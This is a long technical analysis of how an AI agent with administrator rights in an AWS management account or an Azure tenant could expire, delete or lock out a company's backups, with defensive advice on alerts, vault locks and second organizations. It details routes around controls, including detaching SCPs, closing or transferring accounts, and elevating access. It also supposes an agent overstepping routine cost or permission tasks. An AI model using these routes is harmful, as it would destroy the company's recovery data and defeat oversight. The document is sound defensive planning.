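When someone creates a member account through AWS Organizations, AWS adds a role named `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` to it. According to AWS, the role has full administrative permissions in the new account, and any identity in the management account that has permission to use the role can do so. An agent with administrator rights in the management account would either already have that permission or be able to grant it to itself.

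This route works by default only in accounts that the organization created. If the company opened the backup account separately and then invited it to join, the role is absent and, according to AWS's *Manage member accounts*, the management account has no administrative access to it by default. The company can add the role by hand, and AWS (2025) recommends giving it the standard name for consistency. An invited account may therefore have the role because somebody added it years ago.

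In the example company, the agent's tasks include opening accounts. If it opened the backup account, that account almost certainly has the role. An owner can check by looking for any role that identities in the management account can assume. Searching by name could miss it, because whoever creates an account can give the role a different name.

The company can require a second sign-in factor or a particular network address before anyone uses the role. If it writes those conditions into a policy in the management account, though, an administrator there can edit them.

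### Access through IAM Identity Center

The management account may still have access to an invited account without the administrator role through IAM Identity Center. The service is off until someone in the management account enables it. AWS then creates a service-linked role (a role that an AWS service uses for its own work) in every account in the organization, including accounts that join later. According to AWS, this role lets Identity Center manage roles and policies inside each account.

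Administrators grant access with a permission set, a template containing one or more policies. When an administrator assigns a permission set to a user for an account, Identity Center creates a matching role in that account, and the user can sign in with it (AWS, 2025). The agent could therefore give a user it controls full administrator rights in the backup account without approval from anyone in that account.

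The company can also register another account as a delegated administrator for Identity Center, which gives that account nearly the same reach. It can manage permission sets for member accounts, turn users' access on and off, configure multi-factor authentication and change the directory that supplies users. It cannot manage permission sets that already apply to the management account. If a company guarded its management account carefully but gave the delegated account to its help desk, the help desk would have a way into the backups.

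If the company keeps its user list in an outside directory, anyone who can add a name to the backup administrators' group there may also gain access to the backup account without changing anything in AWS.

Backup staff who sign in only through Identity Center can also be locked out. An administrator can turn off their access during an incident, and the management account can delete the whole Identity Center configuration. The copies would be intact, but the people who know how to restore them could not sign in.

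AWS's *Account access manager* describes a newer feature that gives Identity Center users access to roles that already exist in an account. An audit that covers only permission sets could miss these assignments.

### Access through CloudFormation StackSets

StackSets lets a company create, update or delete the same resources in many accounts with one operation. A security team might use it to install a logging tool in every account.

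With "service-managed" permissions, nobody has to prepare each target account, because AWS creates the roles it needs. Somebody must first activate trusted access, which is off by default and allows an AWS service to operate across the organization. AWS then adds a service-linked role and a second role, whose name starts with `stacksets-exec-`, to each account that receives a deployment.

The agent could use a stack set to create an administrator role in the backup account. If it was allowed to assume that role, it could then enter the account and do everything described above. The stack set itself isn't a direct way to delete an existing recovery point, because it manages only the resources in its own template.

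A company can also set StackSets to deploy automatically to any account that joins an organizational unit. A backup account that joins the organization by invitation lacks the usual administrator role, but a StackSet could create an equivalent one when someone moves the account into that unit.

The management account can register up to five accounts as delegated administrators, which can also use StackSets. In its documentation for China, AWS warns that the management account cannot restrict delegated administrators to particular organizational units or operations. Anyone who controls a delegated administrator account probably has as much power over the backup account through StackSets as an administrator in the management account.

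### Central root access

Some tasks in a member account normally require its root user. Central root access lets the management account, or a delegated administrator for IAM (AWS's permission system), perform a few of them without signing in as root. According to AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts*, the company must enable the feature and can choose between two capabilities, one for deleting root credentials and one for the other privileged tasks.

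The feature permits much less than its name suggests. AWS offers five task policies, and each session must use one of them:

- Check the status of the root user's credentials.
- Delete those credentials.
- Allow password recovery for a root user that has no credentials.
- Remove a policy that blocks everyone from an S3 storage bucket.
- Remove a policy that blocks everyone from a queue in SQS, AWS's message service.

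A session lasts at most 15 minutes and can perform only its task, as AWS explained when it introduced the feature. None of the tasks involves AWS Backup or encryption keys, so the agent could not use a session to delete a recovery point or the vault's key.

The credential tasks can still affect backups indirectly. Deleting the backup account's root credentials removes a login that the company may be keeping for emergencies. Once password recovery is allowed, anyone who can read the root user's email could set a new password, sign in as root and empty an unlocked vault. The company should keep that mailbox out of reach of the people and agents who run the management account.

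The S3 task matters to companies that store database exports in an ordinary bucket, outside AWS Backup. A central root session can remove a bucket policy that denies everyone, even if that policy is the only thing preventing the exports from being deleted.

AWS notes that an SCP denying all root access in a member account blocks these sessions too. But the management account controls the SCP.

### What an SCP does and whom it binds

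An SCP limits permissions but never grants them. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an identity in a member account can perform an action only if its own permissions and the SCPs at every level from the organization's root down to the account all allow it.

The limit applies to a member account's root user and delegated administrators, but not to identities in the management account, service-linked roles or identities from outside the organization.

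Whether an SCP restricts the agent depends on which identity the agent is using. Suppose an SCP on the backup account forbids deleting recovery points. If the agent enters through `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` and tries to delete one, AWS refuses the request because the agent is acting as a role in a member account. The agent can then return to its own identity in the management account, where no SCP applies, and detach the policy. If the vault has no lock, the next attempt succeeds, although detaching the SCP takes an extra step and adds an entry to the activity log.

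An administrator can also turn off SCPs for the whole organization, which detaches all of them. Turning them back on restores only the default `FullAWSAccess` policy, which allows everything. Somebody must reattach the rest by hand, which will be slow if the company has no separate record of where each one belonged.

### How an SCP can block the owner's restores

Restrictive SCPs can prevent staff in the backup account from restoring anything. AWS attaches the `FullAWSAccess` policy by default and warns that if somebody removes it without a replacement, every AWS action from the affected member accounts fails. Removing it at the organization's root would also break production, so somebody would notice immediately.

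A narrower SCP may do more harm because nobody notices it until they need a restore. AWS provides data on when identities in each account last used each service, and suggests using it to deny services that an account does not need. Suppose a manager asks the agent to tighten permissions. The data correctly shows that nobody in the backup account has used RDS (whose commands also control Aurora) for a year, because nobody has run a test restore. The agent denies RDS, and the company finds out only when it tries to restore its database and fails.

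The nightly copies might keep arriving throughout that year, because the role that receives them in the backup account is probably a service-linked role, which SCPs do not affect. Successful copy jobs therefore do not show that a restore would work.

Vault locks do not help here. If an administrator in the management account is available and willing, they can undo the SCP in minutes. With an air-gapped vault, the company can instead use a recovery account in a second organization, because the first organization's SCPs do not apply to identities in that account.

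### Resource control policies

A resource control policy (RCP), the counterpart of an SCP, limits what any identity can do to resources in member accounts, including identities from other accounts and organizations. SCPs cannot restrict the management account's identities, so a company might hope to protect its vaults with an RCP.

However, RCPs do not cover AWS Backup. They apply only to the services listed in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, and AWS Backup is missing from both an older edition, which lists 25 services, and a newer one, which lists about 60.

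Both editions include AWS's key management service, so the company could use an RCP to limit who can use the vault's customer managed key. The limit would apply even to identities from the management account, but an administrator there could detach the RCP, as with an SCP.

An RCP can also cause a lockout. If it denies decryption with the vault's key, staff may be unable to restore the Aurora copies until somebody detaches it. RCPs do not affect AWS managed keys or resources outside the organization, so they should not be able to block the AWS-owned key of an air-gapped vault.

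### Which losses each power can cause

The table covers the case where the backup account stays open and customer managed keys encrypt the copies in both ordinary vaults. "Lockout" in the air-gapped column means that accounts in the same organization cannot restore, though a recovery account in a second organization may still be able to.

| Power of the management account | Works by default? | Ordinary vault, no lock | Ordinary vault, compliance mode | Air-gapped vault, AWS-owned key |
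|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the administrator role | In accounts the organization created, not in invited ones | All four losses | Key loss, lockout, expiry | Lockout, expiry |
| Assign access in Identity Center | After the company enables it | All four losses | Key loss, lockout, expiry | Lockout, expiry |
| Deploy a role with StackSets | After the company activates trusted access | All four losses | Key loss, lockout, expiry | Lockout, expiry |
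| Run a central root session | After the company enables it | None directly | None directly | None directly |
| Attach a restrictive SCP | After the company enables SCPs | Lockout, expiry | Lockout, expiry | Lockout, expiry |
| Attach a restrictive RCP | After the company enables RCPs | Lockout | Lockout | Probably none |
| Detach a backup policy or turn off cross-account copying | If the company uses these features | Expiry | Expiry | Expiry |

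If an administrator attaches a restrictive SCP to the production account, it can stop the backup role from sending new copies, and the existing copies can then expire without being replaced. Detaching a protective SCP deletes nothing by itself, but it can expose an unlocked vault or a key to anyone who already has permissions in the backup account.

The management account also controls AWS's organization-wide setting for multi-party approval. A company that relies on an approval team should test whether emergency access still works after somebody turns the setting off.

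### Emptying a locked vault by waiting

The agent can cause expiry without entering the backup account. Suppose the nightly plan comes from a backup policy, the vault is in compliance mode, and each copy is retained for 35 days. On day 0, after that night's copy has arrived, a manager asks the agent to reduce the storage bill, and the agent detaches the backup policy from the production account.

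The lock has no effect because nobody has requested an early deletion. On day *n* the vault holds 35 − *n* copies, and the last one expires on day 35.

If the company had kept each copy for 365 days, and had done so for at least a year, the vault would hold 365 − *n* copies and would empty on day 365.

| Day | Copies left, 35-day retention | Copies left, 365-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 365 |
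| 2 | 33 | 363 |
| 7 | 28 | 358 |
| 30 | 5 | 335 |
| 35 | 0 | 330 |
| 90 | 0 | 275 |
| 365 | 0 | 0 |

The longer retention period gives the company 330 more days to notice, but the newest copy still dates from day 0. If the company loses its production database on day 90, it can recover the data from day 0 but must reconstruct everything since. Under the shorter period, it would have no copy to recover.

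The extra time is also expensive. Every Aurora copy is a full one, so 365 daily copies take up roughly ten times as much space as 35. If the vault's maximum retention period allows it, the company could instead keep daily copies for 35 days and one copy a month for a year, which adds only about a dozen copies. After day 35 the company would still have its monthly copies, though the newest might be up to a month older than day 0.

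Turning off cross-account copying would empty the vault on the same schedule, but the production account would keep making its own backups. If the agent detaches the policy, those backups stop too, and because the company keeps its originals for only a week, from about day 7 its only backups would be the shrinking set of copies in the backup account.

### What monitoring would have shown

The first evidence appears on day 0. AWS Organizations sends a record of its requests to CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. According to AWS's *Welcome* (2026), the log shows what each request was, who made it and when. The agent's request to detach the policy would be on record within the normal delay, but it would look like routine work by an authorized administrator, so the company needs an alert for this specific change. The cross-account copying switch is part of AWS Backup, so the company should set a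 separate alert for it.

The two changes look different on the first day. If copying is turned off, the production backup job succeeds but the copy job should fail, which would trigger an ordinary alert for failed jobs. If the policy is detached, no job runs, so a dashboard that counts failures would still show zero.

AWS Backup's cross-account monitoring page would show that the jobs had stopped to anyone who looked for missing entries. The management account can also turn this monitoring off. Finished jobs then stay on the page for 30 days, but new ones never appear. On day 10, someone glancing at the page would still see about three weeks of successful jobs. The last of them would disappear on day 30, when five copies would be left in the vault.

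Compliance reports are another possible check. AWS (2023) extended AWS Backup Audit Manager, its reporting tool, to delegated backup administrators, who can now create reports across the organization's accounts. A monthly report might arrive as late as day 30, when a company with 35-day retention has five days left. A company with 365-day retention would still have 335 copies but would be missing a month of data.

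The most useful alert is probably a simple daily check in the backup account that warns its owner if the newest copy in the vault is more than a day or two old. This catches a detached policy, a disabled switch, a failed key or a new SCP on production, and it does not depend on the organization's monitoring page. In the example, the owner would get the warning around day 2, with 33 copies left. An administrator who entered the backup account could disable the check, so it would be safer if a system outside the account also warned the owner when the check did not run.

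The owner of the backup account cannot reattach the policy. If cross-account copying is still on, an administrator in the production account can write a local backup plan and resume the nightly copies without the management account. If cross-account copying is off, that administrator can only make backups within the production account. In either case, the backup account's owner can place a legal hold on the 33 remaining copies.

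## Closing, removing or transferring the AWS account that holds the vault

A legal hold, like a vault lock, works only while the backup account exists. The AI agent can close that account from the management account without entering it, and AWS deletes its contents after 90 days. The agent can also remove the account from the organization, which leaves the backups in place but ends the nightly copies. The backup account's owner may be able to put the backups out of the agent's reach by separating the account from the organization in a similar way.

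### Closing the account from above

To close a member account, an administrator in the management account needs the `organizations:CloseAccount` permission and the account's 12-digit number. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, AWS accepts the request at once and carries it out in the background. The account's status is "PENDING_CLOSURE" for a few minutes and then "SUSPENDED".

Nobody has to empty the account first, even if it contains a locked vault.

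In the console, the administrator must type the account number to confirm, but on the command line the number is part of the command. A successful command produces no output (AWS, 2025). If a manager asks the agent to close unused accounts and it judges use by sign-ins, it could easily include the backup account, because nobody works there day to day.

The management account can close a member account only if the organization has all features enabled. If a company uses its organization only to combine bills, somebody must sign in to the member account as its root user to close it. An intruder with an ordinary administrator role in the backup account can't close it directly.

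SCPs cannot stop the agent in the management account, but AWS's *Protecting member accounts from closure with Amazon Organizations* describes identity policies that deny requests to close chosen accounts.

AWS also limits how many accounts an organization can close in any 30-day period. The limit is 250 for organizations with fewer than 1,250 accounts, 20% of member accounts for those with up to 5,000, and 1,000 for larger ones. Some AWS pages still list an older limit of 10%. AWS does not raise the 30-day limit on request, and only three closures can be in progress at a time.

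The quota would slow an attack on a very large company, but it does not protect any particular account. In the example company, the agent could close the production and backup accounts within minutes of each other.

### What stops and who finds out

Once the account is closed, staff can sign in only to view past bills, use the account settings or contact AWS Support. AWS says that requests from other accounts that had permission to use the closed account's resources "should fail", and these would include production's nightly copy. Closure can take several hours to take effect in every Region and service.

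AWS emails a confirmation to the closed account's root user address. If the agent opened the account, it may have chosen that address, and perhaps nobody reads the mailbox. The AWS Organizations console shows the account as "CLOSED" for up to 90 days, and CloudTrail records a `CloseAccountResult` event when the closure succeeds. The `AccountDepartedOrganization` event appears in the management account's history after the 90 days, which is too late to help.

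Closure also stops the daily check on the newest copy if that check runs inside the backup account, so the warning has to come from outside the account. But user-created CloudTrail trails can keep delivering events after closure, so the company may still have evidence of what happened.

Closing an account can also break the company's email. Suppose the company registered its domain name in the production account through Route 53, AWS's domain service, and the agent closes that account. AWS sends daily warnings for up to five days and then suspends the domain, which stops email to addresses that use it. Depending on the registrar, AWS may delete the domain within 30 days.

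The company needs email to recover the account, but it needs the account to reinstate the domain. AWS warns that the same problem affects other member accounts whose root email addresses use that domain. Closing the production account could therefore make the backup account harder to recover. If the approval team uses company email addresses, it could also stop receiving its voting codes.

### Who can reopen it

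To reopen the account, the company must ask AWS Support during the 90 days after closure, which AWS calls the "post-closure period". If the closed account belongs to an organization, AWS tells customers to submit the request from the management account. A post on AWS's cloud operations blog instead tells them to log in to the closed account and open a support ticket there.

This matters a lot if an intruder controls the management account, because the backup account's owner may be unable to undo the closure without that account. The owner should try both routes, but may have no root login because, according to AWS, new member accounts no longer come with root credentials by default.

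An unpaid balance can bring the deadline forward. AWS must receive any outstanding balance within 30 days of closure, according to its main documentation. AWS's *Why do I get an error when I try to close my AWS account?* allows 60 days, but it is safer to assume 30.

AWS sends the bill at the beginning of the month after closure, so a company that closed an account on 2 January might not receive it until about the last day for paying. Anyone trying to reopen an account should ask Support for the balance straight away.

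### A 365-day lock on an account that closes

If nobody reopens the account in time, AWS deletes the vault's contents, "even if AWS Backup Vault Lock was in place", so a compliance lock evidently lasts only as long as the account.

Suppose the company keeps each daily copy for 365 days in a compliance-locked vault. The agent closes the account on day 0, just after that day's copy arrives.

| Day | What happens |
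|---|---|
| 0 | The agent closes the account, staff lose access and new copies stop |
| 30 | Last day to pay an outstanding balance, if the company wants to reopen the account |
| 90 | Last day to reopen the account |
| After 90 | AWS permanently closes the account and deletes the vault's contents |
| 365 | The newest copy would have expired |

The newest copy loses 365 − 90 = 275 days of retention. A copy with 200 days left at closure loses 110 days, and a copy with 90 days or fewer left loses none. If the vault was full, 275 copies would still have been within their retention periods on day 90. For an account that closes on 1 March, day 90 is 30 May.

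With 35-day retention, every copy would reach its expiry date well before AWS deletes the account's contents. Each copy would be kept for the full period promised, but the company could not restore anything while the account was closed. Although AWS says the backups stay "intact" for the 90 days, a company that reopens its account on day 60 may not find copies that were due to expire on day 35.

Amazon S3 has a separate time lock for files in storage buckets, called Object Lock. Its compliance mode probably does not protect those files from account closure either. After the post-closure period, AWS deletes all of the account's content and resources, and the only exception it lists is CloudTrail trails. Storing database exports under Object Lock in the same backup account therefore adds no protection against closure.

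### Restoring from the vault while the account is closed

The company cannot restore from an ordinary vault in a closed account until it reopens the account. With an air-gapped vault, an approval team can still let another account restore or copy the backups until the post-closure period ends. After that, AWS says the backups are "no longer accessible".

The company must have assigned an approval team before the closure, because nobody can use AWS Backup in the closed account to assign one. The recovery account must also stay open, but the agent can close it too if it belongs to the same organization.

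Sharing a vault through AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM) is less reliable than multi-party approval. AWS's general rule is that other accounts lose access to an account's shared resources when it closes, and multi-party approval is the only way it describes to reach a vault whose owner account has closed. A company should therefore assume that its RAM share will stop working if the owner account closes.

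If an air-gapped vault uses a customer managed key from the backup account, closing that account probably makes the key unusable, which would also prevent recovery through multi-party approval. Keeping the key in another account avoids this only if that account stays open. If that account is in the same organization, the agent could close it and leave the vault alone. The copies would still appear in the vault, but restores would probably fail, and after 90 days AWS would delete the key with the rest of the closed account's contents. The default AWS-owned key does not have this weakness.

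A company that gets emergency access should restore the latest copy of its database. If it needs the year of history, it should also, before day 90, copy the older recovery points into a vault it controls.

### Removing the account from the organization

Removing the backup account from its organization makes it a standalone account. According to AWS's *Considerations before removing an account from an organization*, "no direct changes are made to the account", so its vaults, locks, keys and recovery points remain. A member account can also leave at its own request, with much the same result.

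AWS allows an account to be removed from its organization only if the account is not a delegated administrator for any service and, if the organization created it, is at least four days old. The account also needs its own contact details, payment method, support plan and verified phone number. AWS does not automatically collect these for accounts created inside an organization, so the agent's first attempt to remove such an account may fail. The agent could enter the account and fill in the missing details, but it would have to get past the phone verification.

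The table compares closure with the ways an account can leave its organization.

| | Closed | Removed, or left by itself | Transferred to another organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recovery points | Unavailable, then deleted after 90 days | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New copies from production | Stop | Stop | Stop, unless production moves too |
| SCPs | Make no practical difference | No longer apply | The new organization's SCPs apply instead |
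| RAM shares of an air-gapped vault | Probably stop working | May end for accounts in the old organization | May end for accounts in the old organization |
| Billing | Final bills for past use and existing commitments | The account pays for itself | The new organization pays |

If the vault account moves to another organization, new copies from the production account stop, because AWS Backup requires both accounts to be in the same organization. Copying can resume if the production account moves there too and the new organization's management account turns on cross-account copying.

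AWS does not delete `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` when an account leaves an organization, so the old management account can still have access to the backup account. The agent could use the role to enter the backup account as before, and no SCP would now limit what it did there.

However, once the account is removed from the organization, the agent can no longer close it with a single call. A compliance-locked vault is safer in a standalone account with no leftover roles than in an organization whose management account an intruder controls.

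Access rules can also break when an account leaves its organization. Some companies write policies that grant access to anyone in their organization, based on its ID. If the vault's key is in another account and the key policy has this condition, the backup account could be unable to decrypt its own copies from the day it leaves. Whoever plans the move should check the key policy first and run a test restore afterwards.

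The effect on vault shares is harder to predict. According to AWS, RAM used to remove a departing account from shares made at the organization level. Vault shares always name individual accounts, so they may behave differently. AWS (2026) introduced a setting, `RetainSharingOnAccountLeaveOrganization`, that keeps a share working when an account leaves. With the setting on, RAM treats accounts in the same organization as external, so they must accept an invitation before using the share. AWS's examples are all network resources, so a company should test the setting with a vault before relying on it. Shares with accounts already outside the organization should continue as before.

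### Transferring directly to another organization

Until November 2025, an account changing organizations had to become standalone in between, which meant setting up a payment method, contact information and support plan just for that interval. AWS (2025) removed this step, so the account now moves directly from the governance and billing of one organization to those of the other.

To transfer the backup account, the new organization's management account sends an invitation, which someone in the backup account must accept within 15 days. The old management account does not have to approve the transfer, but the person accepting needs the `organizations:LeaveOrganization` permission, which the old organization can block with an SCP.

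The old organization might not notice the transfer for a while. According to AWS, CloudTrail records the acceptance in the account that accepts, not in the old management account's log. AWS emails the owner of the inviting organization and the owner of the transferred account. An administrator of the old organization could still see that the account was missing from its list of accounts.

The account joins the new organization at its root, so any policies attached to the root apply to it. Its Reserved Instances and Savings Plans (discounts in return for a spending commitment) move with it.

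AWS (2025) does not allow the transfer of closed or suspended accounts. If the agent closes the backup account first, the owner must get AWS Support to reopen it before transferring it.

### Escape and theft use the same route

Suppose the owner of the backup account learns that an intruder controls the management account. A transfer could save the existing copies:

1. An administrator of a second, uncompromised organization invites the backup account.
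2. The owner deletes every role in the backup account that the old management account can use.
3. The owner accepts the invitation.
4. The owner checks the roles again, because the intruder could have recreated one through Identity Center or StackSets before the transfer.
5. The owner updates any policy that contains the old organization's ID and runs a test restore.

The intruder can close the account in minutes, so the company should create the second organization well before it needs it. The backup account also cannot leave its current organization while it is a delegated administrator, and the compromised management account controls that registration. This is another reason to give the delegated role to a different account.

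An intruder who has taken over the backup account can use the same procedure. With an ordinary administrator role, the intruder cannot delete copies from a compliance-locked vault or close the account. But the intruder could invite the account into their own organization, accept the invitation, and close the account from the new management account. The rightful owner would have 90 days to persuade AWS Support to intervene, while the account belonged to the intruder's organization. If the vault had a 365-day lock, this would destroy the copies much sooner than waiting for them to expire.

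AWS is mainly worried that attackers who compromise a member account can take it out of the organization to escape the organization's controls. On its blog, AWS recommends an SCP that denies `organizations:LeaveOrganization`. It also suggests keeping one organizational unit free of this SCP, so that the management account can move an account there when there is a good reason for it to leave.

The SCP prevents the theft, but it also prevents the backup account from leaving the organization to escape the management account, since only the management account can lift it. A company therefore has to decide which account it trusts more. For most companies, the SCP is probably right, because more people and programs are likely to hold credentials in member accounts than in the management account. The example company is less typical because an AI agent has administrator rights in the management account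 and nobody does daily work in the backup account. The ability to leave may therefore be worth more to it than protection against theft.

### Unpaid bills

After the backup account is removed from the organization, AWS charges the account's own payment method, which may be a card that somebody entered years earlier. New charges no longer appear on the organization's bill, so a failed payment could go unnoticed.

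AWS can suspend an account for non-payment, and a suspended account cannot move to another organization. The 90-day timetable applies to accounts that a customer has closed, so a company should not assume it has 90 days after a suspension for non-payment. Before removing a backup account from its organization, the company should confirm that the new payment method works and that somebody receives the bills.

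A direct transfer avoids most of this risk because the new organization pays from the start. It must still pay its own bills, and an expired card could go unnoticed if the organization exists only for recovery.

### Closing the management account or deleting the organization

To close the management account, someone must sign in to it as the root user and use the account page. The AWS Organizations console and the `CloseAccount` call cannot close it, so an agent that has administrator rights but not the root login cannot close the account.

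AWS's *Closing a management account in your organization* requires the company to close or remove all member accounts before the root user closes the management account. The organization and its policies disappear when the management account's post-closure period ends. If the backup account was also closed, its owner might have to get the management account reopened before requesting that the backup account be reopened.

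A company can also remove all the member accounts, delete the organization, and keep the former management account as a standalone account. It might do this after a merger, because a management account cannot join another organization until its own is deleted.

Closing a member account can be easier than removing it, because closing it does not require separate payment details or a verified phone number. Someone winding up an organization in a hurry may find that AWS won't remove the backup account but will close it immediately. If the company still needs the copies, it should transfer the account to the new organization instead.

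## Azure: tenant administrators, immutable vaults and cancelled subscriptions

Suppose the example company runs on Azure instead of AWS. Its customer database is on a virtual machine in a production subscription, the nightly backup goes to a vault in a separate backup subscription, and both subscriptions belong to one tenant. The AI agent signs in as a Global Administrator of that tenant and can get into the backup subscription more easily than its AWS counterpart can get into a backup account. Microsoft is also less clear than AWS about what happens to a locked vault when its subscription ends.

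### From the tenant to every subscription

Once the agent has turned on the setting that gives a Global Administrator elevated access, it can see every resource in the tenant and assign roles in any subscription. It would need another role to delete a backup, such as Owner, which gives full control of a subscription's resources, but it could assign itself that role.

On AWS, the agent's default access to an account depends on whether the organization created the account or invited it. On Azure, this doesn't matter because the setting covers every subscription in the tenant.

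Elevated access can also outlast the task it was for. Many companies use Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft service that grants powerful roles for a limited time, but Microsoft warns that giving up the Global Administrator role in this service does not turn off elevated access. An engineer who elevated their access for one afternoon could still assign roles in every subscription months later. Elevating access gives the user an Azure role at the top of the hierarchy, so the company can find leftover access by listing the role assignments there.

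One reason Microsoft lists for elevating access is to give an automation app, such as an invoicing or auditing tool, access to all subscriptions. An agent assigned to reduce the cloud bill could get its access this way without being a Global Administrator.

A separate subscription in the same tenant therefore protects backups only from people and programs whose access is limited to the production subscription. A separate tenant is a stronger boundary, because each subscription trusts only one tenant and a Global Administrator cannot use the setting to reach subscriptions in another tenant. However, Azure Backup requires the virtual machine and the vault to be in the same tenant, so a company that wants its backups in a second tenant needs a different design.

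### Which backups can cross subscriptions

Azure Backup has two types of vault, and the data determines which one a company must use. Microsoft lists these data sources:

| Recovery Services vault | Backup vault |
|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines | Azure disks |
| SQL Server and SAP HANA databases inside virtual machines | Azure Blobs (object storage) |
| Azure Files (shared folders) | Azure Database for PostgreSQL |
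| Servers outside Azure, through Microsoft's backup software | Kubernetes services (preview) |

Virtual machines once needed a vault in their own subscription. In *Cross-Subscription Recovery Services Vault?*, a HashiCorp forum post, a user with 38 subscriptions describes planning one vault per location and getting an error when they tried to protect a machine from a different subscription.

Microsoft has since introduced cross-subscription backup for virtual machines in preview. The machine and the vault must be in the same tenant and region. The feature appears in Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China and in the backup module's release notes on PowerShell Gallery, so it is not limited to China. Microsoft dates a similar preview for Azure Files to November 2024.

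Microsoft mentions cross-subscription backup only for virtual machines in its general table of backup limits. A company that backs up SQL Server or SAP HANA databases individually should therefore assume that they need a vault in their own subscription. The example company can avoid this by backing up the whole virtual machine, but Azure Backup sends those backups to the vault once a day, so the company could lose almost a day of transactions.

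AWS Backup makes a recovery point in the production account and then copies it, whereas with Azure's cross-subscription backup, the vault in the backup subscription holds the main backup. According to Microsoft's *Move a Recovery Services vault across Azure subscriptions and resource groups*, only one vault can protect a virtual machine at a time, and Azure Backup cannot move backup data from one Recovery Services vault to another. The company would therefore have no second set of vault backups in production. It might have some recent snapshots, which Azure keeps for quick restores, but people can delete these directly.

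Microsoft's *Generally available* (2023) announced cross-subscription restore, which lets customers restore a virtual machine, or just its disks, to another subscription in the same tenant. If an intruder has damaged the production subscription, the company can rebuild the database in a clean one. This works only if someone has enabled the feature on the vault and whoever runs the restore has permission in the destination subscription. It doesn't help if the company loses control of the whole tenant.

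### Soft delete

Azure's soft delete keeps deleted backups recoverable for 14 days by default and 180 days at most. The first 14 days are free. Deleted vaults can also be recovered.

Microsoft now turns soft delete on by default, but enforcement varies by region and vault type. For Recovery Services vaults, enforcement is generally available in West Central US, East Asia, Australia East, North Europe and East US 2, and in preview in all other public regions. For Backup vaults, it is in preview in three regions, and elsewhere an administrator can still turn soft delete off in the Azure portal.

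Microsoft's description of the preview is inconsistent. Microsoft says that customers cannot disable soft delete in preview regions, but also that they can still use older API versions to disable it there and delete backups immediately. The first statement is probably true only of the portal and current tools. A company whose vault is in a preview region should not rely on default soft delete to stop an Owner from deleting backups immediately.

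An Owner can also weaken soft delete without turning it off, by shortening the retention period. If the company has set the period to 90 days, the agent could reduce it to 14 and then delete the backups. Azure applies the period in force when the backups are deleted, so if the agent does this on 1 March, the company can recover them only until 15 March instead of 30 May.

"Always-on" soft delete, which is irreversible, prevents this. Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults* states that once it is on, nobody, including a Global Administrator, can disable soft delete or shorten its period, though an administrator can lengthen it. Microsoft recommends at least 90 days for important production data. Deleted backups are still lost if nobody notices the deletion before the period ends.

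Soft delete in Azure Backup excludes operational backups of blobs and file shares, which stay with the source data instead of going to a vault. It only partly protects virtual machines' quick-restore snapshots, because somebody can delete them before the soft-delete period ends.

### What a locked vault refuses

Soft delete allows a deletion and keeps the data for a while, whereas immutability blocks the deletion. An Owner can turn off unlocked immutability, but not even a Global Administrator can turn it off once somebody has locked it. Microsoft lists the operations that immutability blocks. In a locked vault, an Owner cannot:

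- delete a recovery point before it expires;
- shorten the retention period in a backup policy;
- switch a machine to a policy with a shorter retention period;
- disable immutability.

The Owner can still change the backup schedule or stop new backups. When stopping backups, the Owner chooses whether Azure keeps the existing ones indefinitely or only until they expire. The agent could choose expiry, which would slowly empty the vault. A backup administrator who suspects an attack could keep existing backups indefinitely, which would work much like a legal hold on AWS but would also stop new backups.

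An Owner can also lengthen the retention period, and nobody could then shorten it. An intruder could use this to run up the company's storage bill.

Microsoft describes no equivalent of AWS's grace time, during which a customer can still remove a new compliance lock. In *Need to have help removing immutability lock*, marcj (2026) asked for help on Microsoft's support forum after enabling immutability before correcting the retention policy. A volunteer moderator replied that the setting was irreversible if marcj had also locked it. Microsoft advises customers to try immutability in its unlocked state and lock it once they are satisfied with the results.

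Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China also describes a newer option that makes each recovery point immutable for a fixed number of days, regardless of how long the backup policy keeps it. In Microsoft's example, the policy keeps recovery points for 180 days, but they are immutable for only the first 30. With daily backups, a full vault would hold about 180 recovery points, and an Owner could delete about 150 of them even though the vault is locked. If soft delete was on, it would still keep the deleted points for at least 14 days. The option saves money, but anyone who relies on a locked vault should check which version of immutability it uses.

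Locked vaults may also use write-once storage, which Microsoft had made generally available for Recovery Services vaults in 14 regions by late 2025. In other regions, the lock already works, and Microsoft will add write-once storage later without moving the data. Like soft delete, these protections do not cover operational backups.

If the company encrypts an immutable vault with a customer-managed key, somebody might still delete that key. Azure Key Vault, which stores such keys, keeps deleted ones recoverable for 90 days by default. Microsoft recommends also turning on purge protection, which prevents anyone from destroying a deleted key before that period ends.

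### Controls that an administrator can remove

A resource lock is an Azure setting that blocks people from deleting or changing a resource, whatever their role permits. An Owner can delete the lock and then the resource, so a resource lock is different from a locked vault despite the similar name. It is useful against accidents and against people without permission to manage locks.

Azure Policy checks resources against rules that a company writes, which could require certain settings on every new vault. Someone who is an Owner of only the subscription should not be able to remove a policy assigned above it. But the agent could give itself the necessary role at the higher level and remove the policy there.

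Multi-user authorization requires a second administrator to permit critical backup operations. A vault needs it, plus either locked immutability or always-on soft delete, to get Microsoft's highest security rating. Multi-user authorization works through a separate Azure resource called a Resource Guard. If the Resource Guard is in the same tenant as the vault, a Global Administrator can presumably gain control of both.

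| Control | What it refuses to an Owner | Can an Owner remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Default soft delete | Immediate permanent deletion | Not where Microsoft fully enforces it, but possibly elsewhere |
| Always-on soft delete | Immediate permanent deletion and a shorter recovery period | No |
| Unlocked immutability | Early deletion and shorter retention | Yes |
| Locked immutability | Early deletion and shorter retention | No |
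| Resource lock | Deleting or changing the resource | Yes |
| Azure Policy | Settings that break the company's rules | Yes, with rights at the level where the policy is assigned |

### The Storm-0501 attack

In August 2025, Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-0501 stole a large company's Azure data, destroyed much of what was left and demanded a ransom. The case is useful evidence because the intruders had the same access as the agent in this section.

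The company's subsidiaries had separate tenants. In one of them, multi-factor authentication and other sign-in rules stopped the group from using privileged accounts. The group then moved through the company's internal networks to a second tenant, where it took over a Global Administrator account that was used by a program and had no multi-factor authentication. The separate tenants slowed the group down but didn't stop it, because their internal networks were connected.

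The group used its Global Administrator role to elevate its access and make itself Owner of every subscription it could reach. Keeping backups in a separate subscription in that tenant would not have stopped it.

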